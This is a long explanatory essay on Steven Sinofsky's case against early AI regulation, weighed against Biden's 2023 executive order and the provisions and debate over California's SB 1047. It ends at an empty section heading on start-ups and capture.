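# Steven Sinofsky's arguments against AI regulation and the defence of California's SB 1047

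## Who Sinofsky is, what SB 1047 required and what he wrote about it

Steven Sinofsky is an American software executive who ran Microsoft Office and later Windows. Since 2023 he has argued that governments are regulating artificial intelligence before anyone knows what its problems are. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Sinofsky's argument and the bill both raise the question of whether a government should impose duties on the makers of a technology before it has done serious damage.

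Sinofsky recounts his career in *Hardcore Software*, a newsletter that began as a serialised memoir of the personal computer industry. He joined Microsoft from graduate school in the late 1980s, worked on programming tools, became technical assistant to Bill Gates and then rose through the Office group to lead it. After the troubled release of Windows Vista, he took over Windows and brought out Windows 7, which was a success, and Windows 8, which he calls "ultimately unsuccessful". From 2006 his job also included compliance with American antitrust oversight of Windows and with a new complaint from the European Union. European regulators had wanted Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without its media player, although Windows had grown by adding functions that other developers could build on. He writes of having to make "bad or dumb software" to satisfy such rules.

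He is also a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and that fought SB 1047 hard. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an article that attacks the veto, names a16z as the leader of the campaign against the bill. The firm devoted a podcast episode to the bill in June 2024, and in a letter of 2 August a16z (2024) told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would hinder innovation and investment. Sinofsky's tie to the firm is an interest that readers should know about, though it hardly explains his views, since his quarrel with regulators goes back to his Microsoft years.

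### Which models the bill covered

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The State Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and after heavy amendment in August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The provisions below come from the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which differs a good deal from the version many people were arguing about in the spring.

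Under SB 1047, a model was a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that computation cost more than $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable estimate, based on average cloud prices when training began.

From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would reset the FLOP figure every year, but it could not change the dollar figure, which would move only with inflation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by 2027. The dollar test would then determine which models were covered. The agency could raise the FLOP figure so that the bill covered fewer models, but lowering it would not bring in any model that cost less than $100 million.

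The bill had separate rules for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on the duties of a developer. Other versions, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, were "covered model derivatives", and the original developer was also responsible for the risks they posed.

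### What a developer had to do

The bill's central concept was "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them; or other harms of comparable gravity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be liable under the bill because its model repeated a chemistry textbook.

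Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, how it would handle later modifications by others and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. A senior employee had to take charge of compliance, and the company had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general the full text on request.

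The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, therefore had no duty to switch off copies on other people's machines. Opponents often described the provision otherwise, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the "kill switch" among the misdescribed provisions.

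Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. This was the bill's strictest provision, and it applied even if no one had yet been harmed.

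SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means taking the precautions a sensible developer would take but not guaranteeing safety. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with other companies would have tied the legal standard to industry practice, so a developer whose precautions fell well behind its rivals' would have had trouble defending them in court.

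After release, the developer had to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026 to examine its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them.

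Under SB 1047, a developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection for reporting such a risk applied even if the employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small to be covered. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees for this purpose. The bill also required owners of very large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

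### When the attorney general could sue

The attorney general could sue over any violation, but the available remedies depended on the consequences. A court could order a company to comply even if no damage had occurred. It could impose a civil penalty under the main provision only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. This threshold was much lower than critical harm, since an injury to one person could be enough if a breach of the act caused it.

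The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30 percent. It also allowed damages, including punitive damages, with no percentage limit.

Wiener's amendments of 15 August 2024 had softened these provisions considerably. In June, the California State Assembly's committee analysis described a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee the regime. The amendments removed this office and left a nine-member board to approve regulations on thresholds and audits. They also removed the criminal penalty for perjury in statements to the state, a requirement of uniform pricing for computing power, and most civil penalties for violations without harm or imminent risk. They replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one of reasonable care, and made the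 $10 million floor for fine-tuning permanent.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said the changes responded to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). Mowshowitz traced many of them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. He thought some of the changes were clear improvements and others were concessions that weakened the bill.

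### Four training runs

Suppose one company spends $80 million on computing power to train a model and another spends $150 million on a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. Two other companies then fine-tune the $150 million model, one for $2 million and the other for $12 million.

| Run | Status under the final text | Who owes the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million training run | Not covered, whatever its FLOP total | Nobody |
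| $150 million training run, above 10^26 FLOP | Covered model | The company that trained it |
| $2 million fine-tune | Derivative, on the usual reading | The original developer; the fine-tuner owes nothing |
| $12 million fine-tune, at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered model in its own right | The fine-tuner |
| $12 million fine-tune, below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Derivative | The original developer |

For the $150 million run, the largest civil penalty would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for each later one. Even the higher figure is small compared with a critical harm, which could mean $500 million in damage in the cyberattack case. Damages would have been a greater legal risk to a company than the penalties, and negligence law already allowed people to sue for them.

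The $2 million fine-tune exposes a flaw in the drafting. The California Legislature's definition of derivatives included fine-tuned copies that stayed at or under 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if the fine-tuning met the same condition of costing more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill therefore treated a $2 million fine-tune as neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, and the original developer might have escaped responsibility for it. The Legislature almost certainly did not intend this. Mowshowitz reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for fine-tunes under $10 million. The Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally would have favoured his reading, though a defendant with good lawyers would have argued for the literal one.

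A start-up that trained models for less than $100 million, and spent no more than $10 million fine-tuning anyone else's, had none of a developer's duties under the act. The law could still affect it indirectly if the large developers whose models it used responded by releasing less.

### What Sinofsky published in 2024

Sinofsky did not write an essay about any of this. *Sitemap*, his newsletter's index, lists thirteen posts for 2024, numbered 213 to 225, and none of their titles mentions SB 1047. Two posts concern Apple's dealings with regulators, and several deal with AI as a product, including whether it needs a new operating system, whether expectations of it are too high and whether using it for schoolwork is cheating. When a16z discussed the bill in its June podcast, *California's Senate Bill 1047*, the speakers were his colleagues Anjney Midha and Derrick Harris. No remark by Sinofsky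 about the bill has turned up, though a list of titles can't rule out a passing comment in the body of a post, on X or in another podcast.

The closest Sinofsky came to writing about SB 1047 was a post from late January 2024, about two weeks before Wiener introduced the bill. In *215. Building Under Regulation*, Sinofsky (2024) criticised the Digital Markets Act, a European law that forced Apple to open the iPhone to rival app stores. He wrote that European regulators act before there is a problem, a harm or a lawsuit. He called this the precautionary principle, the view that a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proven it, and described the principle as "the primary driver of AI regulation these days". He argued instead that "regulation should be rooted in harm". He thought that where a company does not dominate its market, competition and the courts repair harm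 soon enough, and that existing health and safety rules cover the rest.

Sinofsky did not apply that standard to SB 1047, and doing so gives a mixed result. He objects to rules that apply before any harm has occurred, as the bill's protocol, audits and ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model all did. After the August amendments, the main civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat of it. In the same post he preferred the American system to the European one because American regulators need authority from a legislature first. SB 1047 would have supplied that authority, with judges deciding each case. His general argument therefore counts against the bill's preventive requirements but has much less force against its penalties. He made the argument at full length in his November 2023 essay against President Biden's executive order on AI.

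## His 2023 essay against the federal AI order and the first replies

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Sinofsky responded with *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, in which he called the order a "premature and pessimistic political solution to unknown technical problems". The long essay goes through the order section by section, with digressions on Star Trek and the history of the spreadsheet. Its six main arguments vary in strength, and several depend on how much the order demanded of companies.

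### What the order required

Mowshowitz read all of the order's nearly 20,000 words and reported in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded reports, almost entirely from federal agencies. Section 4.2 contained the main duties for companies (Federal Register, 2023).

Those duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The term meant general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to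 report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would take a little under twelve days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the general model threshold was more than 300 times higher.

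The federal order required developers above a threshold to report to the government, but it did not require a licence. Mowshowitz wrote that otherwise you "can do what you want". SB 1047 would have gone further and barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Rules before problems

Sinofsky's central argument is that engineers have to see a technology fail in ordinary use before anyone can write a sensible rule about it. His best example, from his own career, is Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme, which began when the PC was already twenty years old and the company knew how its software went wrong. He asks what would have happened if someone had imposed the programme in 1990, for instance by requiring all software to accept security updates. The industry then lacked the connectivity and testing tools to patch software reliably, so it could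 not have complied. He thought the AI of 2023 was about as mature as the PC of 1990. Banning hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, would be like requiring 1990 software to have no bugs.

This argument is persuasive against rules that demand a technical fix, but the order didn't demand one. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to develop guidelines and benchmarks for testing, and it told developers to share their own results. Sinofsky objects that nobody has a reliable measure of AI capabilities and that NIST works best when it has practical experience to build on. Both points are fair, but they are also reasons for a government to start collecting test results. International Policy Digest's *Biden's AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run* drew that conclusion, arguing that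 better information and more expertise would lower the regulatory burden later.

Sinofsky also wrote that AI had "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". Nick Heer replied in *Managing 'A.I.' Risks*, on his technology blog Pixel Envy, that OpenAI and other companies were already selling access to biased models. Hon (2023), in *Dark; Forward-Looking Barn Door Statements*, thought many of the rules Sinofsky disliked were late responses to demonstrated harms, but admitted to having read only the order's critics, not the order itself. The Star Tribune's *How much regulation of AI is too much?* cited the case of Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in a New Jersey jail because a facial recognition system had misidentified him.

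These examples disprove the claim that AI had caused no problems, but they do little to justify section 4.2, which concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government was acting on those risks before they had caused any damage, as Sinofsky said.

He uses the history of computing to argue for waiting. He imagines a 1970s government that capped the clock speed of microprocessors because calculators were beating people at arithmetic, or limited how many computers could join a network. He also imagines officials letting only IBM build large databases, under rules that IBM had helped to write. He recalls that people did fear computers and databases at the time, but that the government stayed optimistic and the technologies flourished.

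The comparison does not consider who was worried. In Sinofsky's account, the alarm of the 1970s came from books, films and university debates, and he names no maker of microprocessors or databases who shared it. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* quotes the policy analyst Gregory Allen, who thought the statement's effect on Washington was hard to overstate.

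Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and attacked the order on much the same grounds as Sinofsky, was suspicious of the warnings because they came from the early winners in AI, who were not worried enough to stop work. That is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about regulation, but it has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous, and it doesn't account for the academics who were giving similar warnings.

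Sinofsky also claimed, without giving figures, that AI was not advancing at the exponential rate of microprocessors. According to a rough estimate that Mowshowitz reproduces, training GPT-4 took 10^25 FLOP or more, at least thirty times the total for GPT-3, which came out less than three years earlier. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give less than a threefold rise in that time. This estimate is the only figure available, and it is evidence against his claim, although computing power is an input and doesn't measure ability.

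Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky's Post on Regulating A.I* excerpts a post in which the technology writer Ian Betteridge attacked Sinofsky's choice of examples. Betteridge wrote that hardly any field of research outside the humanities is free of regulation. He noted that nobody will get a permit for an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that experimental chemistry in a garage is illegal. He accepts that such rules stifle innovation but considers them entirely justified.

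Betteridge is right that Sinofsky picked technologies that turned out well. But Sinofsky also uses nuclear physics, for the opposite purpose, arguing that government decisions left the United States with plenty of warheads and few power plants. Both descriptions are accurate, and they concern different rules. Betteridge shows that limits on risky research are normal, but not when they should begin. Sinofsky could answer that people knew what radiation and explosives did before anyone regulated their use in garages.

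### The 10^26 line

Sinofsky was most scornful of the compute threshold. He had already attacked the idea in May, when a witness at a congressional hearing proposed regulating by computing power or model size. In *On Congressional Hearings On Artificial Intelligence (May 2023)*, Sinofsky (2023) called that approach "short-sighted" and imagined officials of the early 1970s panicking over "databanks", though even in 1980 a disk drive held only 30 megabytes.

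The essay on the order makes the argument better by imagining a 1980s regulator who noticed that the biggest spreadsheets had 255 rows and concluded that anything larger was too complex for people to understand. The limit came only from how programs stored integers, and it was obsolete within five years. Programmers would also have found a way round any rule based on it. Sinofsky therefore thinks a hard-coded limit pushes innovation in another direction without making anyone safer.

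The analogy fails in one respect, because a legal limit of 255 rows would forbid a 256th, whereas a company that passed 10^26 FLOP had to file a report under the order. The threshold could also change, since the order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The department soon proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept 10^26 for models but raised one criterion for a large cluster, its networking speed, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

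Sinofsky's complaint that computing power is a poor stand-in for danger holds up better. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were well chosen, but he expected that the government might one day have to lower them, because the same 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Sinofsky concluded from the same fact that there should be no threshold, and neither of them proposed a better measure.

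Sinofsky admitted that he had no idea where the figures came from, but guessed that large AI companies had suggested numbers that would not affect their own plans. That guess fits the facts badly. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that existing models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all met the threshold. The Commerce Department later stated that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but large companies were still the most likely to cross it next.

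### Uses that the law already covers

Sinofsky (2023) had made his third argument in April, in *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything*, complaining that people rushing to regulate AI overlooked how much regulation already applied to software. The November essay adds examples. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis can't escape liability by blaming the computer, and discrimination in lending is illegal with or without an algorithm. If the law singles AI out as a special risk, he warns, insurers will charge more to professionals who use it, plaintiffs' lawyers will look for cases, and cautious professions will have an excuse to avoid it.

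In reply to a reader of the April post, Sinofsky described a hospital system that recommends treatment from emergency-room scans. The hospital records the opinions of two doctors and uses the software only as confirmation, so the doctors remain accountable. His argument is strong where a licensed person decides the patient's treatment, and much of the order took the same approach by directing existing agencies to examine AI in their own fields. Sinofsky calls the part on consumers, patients and students "routine government work".

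In Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, Casey Newton illustrated the general position with an analogy he admitted was far too glib. When someone invents the hammer, a government can license every buyer or let anyone have one and prosecute assault. The second policy works because most people don't hit each other with hammers and the police can deal with those who do.

Mowshowitz rejected regulating AI by use for the most capable models, in a companion post that answered the order's critics in general. He argued that if anyone can get a sufficiently powerful model, people will use it for everything it can do. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a law against certain uses comes too late, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Regulating by use would also mean monitoring what every user asks of every general-purpose model, which is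 far more intrusive than monitoring a few very large training runs. According to openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris made a similar argument to Canada's Parliament. He said that governments have to regulate the model itself for the most extreme risks, because the model is the source of the risk, while ordinary uses call for rules about applications. He pointed out that Biden's order did both.

Another reader of the April post had asked Sinofsky whether a desperate state or individual might use AI to invent a weapon too new for anyone to counter in time. He replied that desperate states already use computers, and that restrictions would give governments a monopoly on the technology. His worry about governments is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question about the weapon. Liability law applies only after the harm is done and needs a defendant who can pay. Mowshowitz's case also has a gap,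 because it applies only if models become dangerous enough, and he agreed that those of 2023 were not.

### The 29 officials

The capture argument starts from the fixed cost of compliance. Established companies have lawyers and lobbyists, so a rule that barely slows them can keep a newcomer out, which gives them a strong incentive to help write it. Sinofsky says that few new software companies can meet even ordinary security and privacy standards for selling in the United States. The order named 29 senior officials who would oversee or contribute to AI policy, and in his view only the largest companies could deal with all of them or phone the White House deputy chief of staff who chairs the group.

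Sinofsky's count of 29 is correct, but he misdescribes what the 29 do. They are the chair and 28 named members of the White House AI Council, whose function, according to the Federal Register text, is to coordinate federal agencies. No company had to report to 29 departments. A start-up selling AI to hospitals and banks might deal with several regulators, as it would have before the order.

The Commerce Department's estimates in the Federal Register are stronger evidence. The department estimated that between zero and fifteen companies would be above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". Each would notify the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.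 These figures support Mowshowitz's 2023 argument that such a report would cost very little compared with the computing power for the training run. They come from the agency that wanted the rule, but they would have to be off by a large factor for the rule to burden a start-up.

In *Managing 'A.I.' Risks*, Heer replied that calling the industry nascent was a smokescreen, because many of the businesses building AI were already among the most valuable in the world. He thought it worse to regulate late, which favours companies that have grown rich enough to write the rules, than to regulate early, which may slow a young industry. As evidence, he cited the two critics' own complaints about privacy law. Sinofsky had criticised the patchwork of bills proposed in several states, and Thompson had explained how hard it is to regulate entrenched companies such as Facebook and Google. Heer's reply turns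 the capture argument into a reason for acting early, provided the first rules are light and easy to change.

### Encryption, open models and the slippery slope

The fifth argument is about how governments use their power over a technology. The American government once treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to limit the number of bits in a key. Because it couldn't ban the publication of code, which is free speech, it targeted the finished software, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts. If the government hadn't backed down, Sinofsky argues, there might be no secure online shopping or private messaging. He saw the same approach in the order's language about dangerous capabilities and expected it to lead to an attack on open-source models.

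The order did very little about open models. It asked for public comment on the risks and benefits of publishing the parameters of powerful models, but left developers free to publish them. Mowshowitz joked that a developer could meet the duty to describe its security measures by reporting that it had put the parameters on a file-sharing network. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who favour open models, noted that the threshold was well above any open project of the time.

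Strong encryption protects whoever uses it, so restricting it made ordinary people less safe. An open model that can find software vulnerabilities, however, helps both attackers and defenders. Sinofsky argues that the start-ups shut out by regulation might have built the best defences. Whether defenders would gain more than attackers is an empirical question that the encryption precedent can't settle.

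Sinofsky's fear of what might come next was better founded. The law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the reporting duties might not apply to most AI systems, but that agencies had the discretion to widen them. Mowshowitz called slippery-slope arguments usually valid and said that regulation has strangled much of American life in this way. He also said he would welcome a later ban on open models too dangerous to release. Opponents who saw the order as a first step towards controls on AI development were therefore right about what at least one of its supporters wanted.

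He answered that the critics' only alternative was to do nothing, indefinitely, about a technology that might kill everyone. If that danger is real, a government should not wait for the first disaster, and requesting reports is about the mildest step it can take. The charge is only partly fair to Sinofsky, who would have kept existing law and let Congress act on known problems. But he named no capability or incident short of actual damage that would justify new regulation, so for a harm nobody could undo, his position does amount to doing nothing.

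### An order instead of a law

Sinofsky's last argument, which his critics mostly accepted, was that an executive order comes with no public record of debate and gives opponents no chance to be heard before it takes effect. He wrote that officials ask what they can regulate under old statutes and never ask what they should. His example was the order's definition of AI, which Biden's staff took from a 2020 law that funded AI research. Sinofsky pointed out that it would cover a 1981 spreadsheet that gave buy and sell advice from stock quotes. Mowshowitz also thought the definition was terrible and wondered whether it included automatic toilet flushers. The damage was limited because the reporting duties depended on the much narrower definition of a dual-use foundation model.

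Executive orders are also easy to reverse. Trump cancelled many of Obama's on his first day and Biden cancelled many of Trump's, which Sinofsky compares to building a product under the constant threat of a reorganisation. He was right about Biden's AI order, which Trump said he had revoked in a later order of December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By June 2026 Trump had signed another, in which he widened federal oversight of advanced models and asked for a month's access to them before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

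Heer agreed that an executive order was the wrong instrument but didn't think this justified rejecting AI regulation. Hon defended the order's legitimacy, arguing that an elected government's policy is valid even when technologists dislike it. Sinofsky's complaint that opponents had no say is also too broad. The order's reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents collect information from industry. The Commerce Department took public comments on its 2024 rule, though it had already sent companies a compulsory survey that January.

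This argument is only about who should decide on AI regulation. Sinofsky told those who believed AI was dangerous to "embark on the legislative process" and test their fears democratically. Three months later, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate.

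## The same arguments in the 2024 fight over SB 1047

Other people made most of the same objections to SB 1047 that Sinofsky had made to the executive order. The most careful critic was Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the loudest was a16z. Senator Wiener, several prominent computer scientists and Mowshowitz answered them. Wiener kept amending the bill, so some objections that were right at first were wrong a few weeks later.

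### Known facts

Within days of SB 1047's introduction, Ball wrote in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional, that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development". "All" was an exaggeration, since the bill was aimed at models near the frontier. He was referring to a clause in the February text that imposed a long list of duties on a developer unless it could "reasonably exclude", before training, the possibility that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one.

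Ball thought nobody could honestly make that judgement, because models pick up abilities in training that their developers did not predict, and a dangerous act can consist of harmless parts. To illustrate the second point, he posed in broken English as the IT director of a wastewater plant and got GPT-4 to write an email telling staff to reset their passwords. Whether such an email leads to disaster depends on the plant's defences, which the developer can't know. The final bill met part of this objection by requiring the specific tests before release instead of before training.

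In April 2024 the blog Marginal Revolution published *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, an email in which Ball (2024) called the bill's scenarios science fiction written into law. Mowshowitz replied to such critics in his *Guide to SB 1047* that $500 million in damage was hardly imaginary, since the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 seemed to have cost more. AI didn't cause that failure, so the example shows only that computer failures can be that expensive.

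By August, Ball was making a more general case. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that policy "should react to known facts", and he didn't count anyone's guesses about AI, including his own, as facts. He asked readers to imagine a law passed in 1984, the year the Macintosh came out, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. The comparison doesn't fit the amended bill, under which developers would be liable for a critical harm only if their own lack of care had caused or materially enabled it. His demand for evidence is harder to answer. He conceded that if AI were becoming that dangerous, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with it, and he promised to change his mind if new evidence appeared.

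Mowshowitz argued that a response to exponential change always comes too early or too late. The leading labs expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, within three to five years, which he counted as one to three product cycles. He agreed that it was too soon for detailed technical rules, and thought this was a reason to make companies disclose their plans and test results. He argued that without disclosure, it would always seem too early to regulate until a crisis came, and a legislature acting in a crisis would write a much harsher law.

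Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gave a different reason for not waiting. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) pointed to an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. For far more capable models, he wrote, "we cannot wait for their open release before acting". Wiener's office had helped to arrange the article. Bengio also wrote that companies must not evaluate themselves, though the bill left them to assess their own risks and had outsiders audit their compliance. A week earlier, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) had called the bill the "bare minimum" and stressed that it involved no licences.

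Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, defended the bill in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*, and debated it with readers in the comments. One reader compared the bill to regulating the first carmakers before anyone had died in an accident. Aaronson asked whether nuclear power should have gone unregulated until Three Mile Island, and whether the industry would be better off today if regulation had prevented that accident. American reactors already had a regulator when the accident happened in 1979, which weakens his example.

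He also argued that people who think it ridiculous that today's AI could cause serious harm have no reason to fear liability, since they would pay nothing unless harm occurred. A reader called Neil pointed out that companies would have to write safety plans either way. He also expected them to copy one another's plans, since following common practice is the best defence in court, and one shared mistake would then leave them all exposed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that variety among plans helps only if something selects the better ones, and that competition between labs selects the worse ones. Neil was probably right about the copying, because the bill required courts to compare each developer's plan with its rivals'.

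Ball agreed with the bill's supporters more than his headlines suggest. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he mentioned that he had written in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models, so he accepted that a government could collect information before any harm occurred. Mowshowitz called SB 1047 fundamentally a transparency bill. They disagreed about the rest of the bill, especially its liability provisions.

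### The $100 million line

The February text covered models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model that could be expected to match their performance on standard benchmarks, even if it was trained with less computing power. Ball objected that the second condition would catch start-ups, since open models were already matching GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its parameters. Mowshowitz answered in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the point was to make powerful models safe, and that computing power was only the best available way to identify them.

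Wiener dropped the performance test and added a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Without the cost requirement, Brookings explains, falling computing prices would eventually have brought smaller companies under the bill. In a letter of 1 July to a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that the 10^26 figure excluded existing public models, which testers had already checked for highly hazardous capabilities. He added that the state could revise the figure.

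Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, had already rejected both numbers in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He argued that any fixed FLOP count would soon be obsolete. He thought the dollar figure was no better, because nobody had settled whether it included data, salaries, earlier training runs or human feedback. The bill's final text settled this by counting only the cost of computing power. His point about obsolescence conflates two trends. Cheaper computing pushes more developers over a FLOP threshold, a problem the cost test dealt with. Better algorithms let a capable model stay below the threshold, and the cost test made that problem worse.

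In its letter of 2 August, a16z pointed out that the export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer in a way that would include today's smartphones, which is a good precedent for numerical thresholds becoming outdated. The letter's evidence about AI is weaker. It says that three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developers of those models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1) had trained them from scratch rather than fine-tuning existing ones. The letter also says that start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, but raising that much is different from spending it on computing power for one model.

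Mowshowitz admitted that the numbers were somewhat arbitrary and compared them to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. He thought testing for capabilities instead would have been worse, because a developer can easily make a model fail a particular benchmark. Whenever a draft let officials adjust the threshold, opponents said officials would abuse the power, so Wiener fixed the dollar amount in the bill. Even then, only about a quarter of people in an informal survey that Mowshowitz mentions were confident that officials couldn't lower it.

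Sinofsky's complaint about hard-coded limits therefore applies to the final bill, except that this limit would have become too loose with age.

### Crimes, contracts and carelessness

Ball noted in February that all the harms in the bill were already illegal. a16z listed the federal laws against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and computer crime, and argued that a special law for AI would add little to them. But those laws punish the attacker. Claims that a company carelessly supplied the means fall mostly under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries.

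According to Brookings, AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law, and the bill largely clarified what that duty meant for the most powerful models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists the same point among the supporters' arguments. Mowshowitz argued from it that if the bill banned only what was already unlawful, it could threaten only companies whose business depended on carelessness. That argument is too simple, because a law can leave a duty unchanged and still make it more expensive to meet. By his own account, the bill added published plans and test results that plaintiffs could use as evidence, yearly audits, and the power for the attorney general to sue.

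The best reply to Wiener in a16z's letter is that existing liability was narrower than he claimed. Most people use software under a contract, and California courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses that a contract governs. SB 1047 would have added large penalties and allowed a court to order a model's shutdown or deletion, even if the developer had never sold it. The argument about contracts matters little for the worst harms, because people killed in an attack on a water system would have no contract with the developer. But a16z was right that the bill would have intervened earlier than tort law, which generally compensates people after an injury.

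Wiener's letter told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But according to Brookings, the bill at that stage also allowed suits over negligent practices before any harm. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to blaming carmakers for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. If developers could already be liable in tort, as Wiener said, Midha was asking for less liability than existing law imposed.

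Ball was more worried about uncertainty. He had hoped that a safety plan as good as its competitors' would largely protect a developer in court, which was how he read Anthropic's proposed amendments. The final text made the plan only one of several factors. He feared that juries, influenced by the state's non-binding safety guidelines, would in effect hold developers liable however careful they had been. Mowshowitz argued that the alternatives to the reasonable care standard were that kind of strict liability or a government checklist, and that developers would like both less. Ball was right that the standard is vague, but other industries already operate under it.

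### Start-ups and capture

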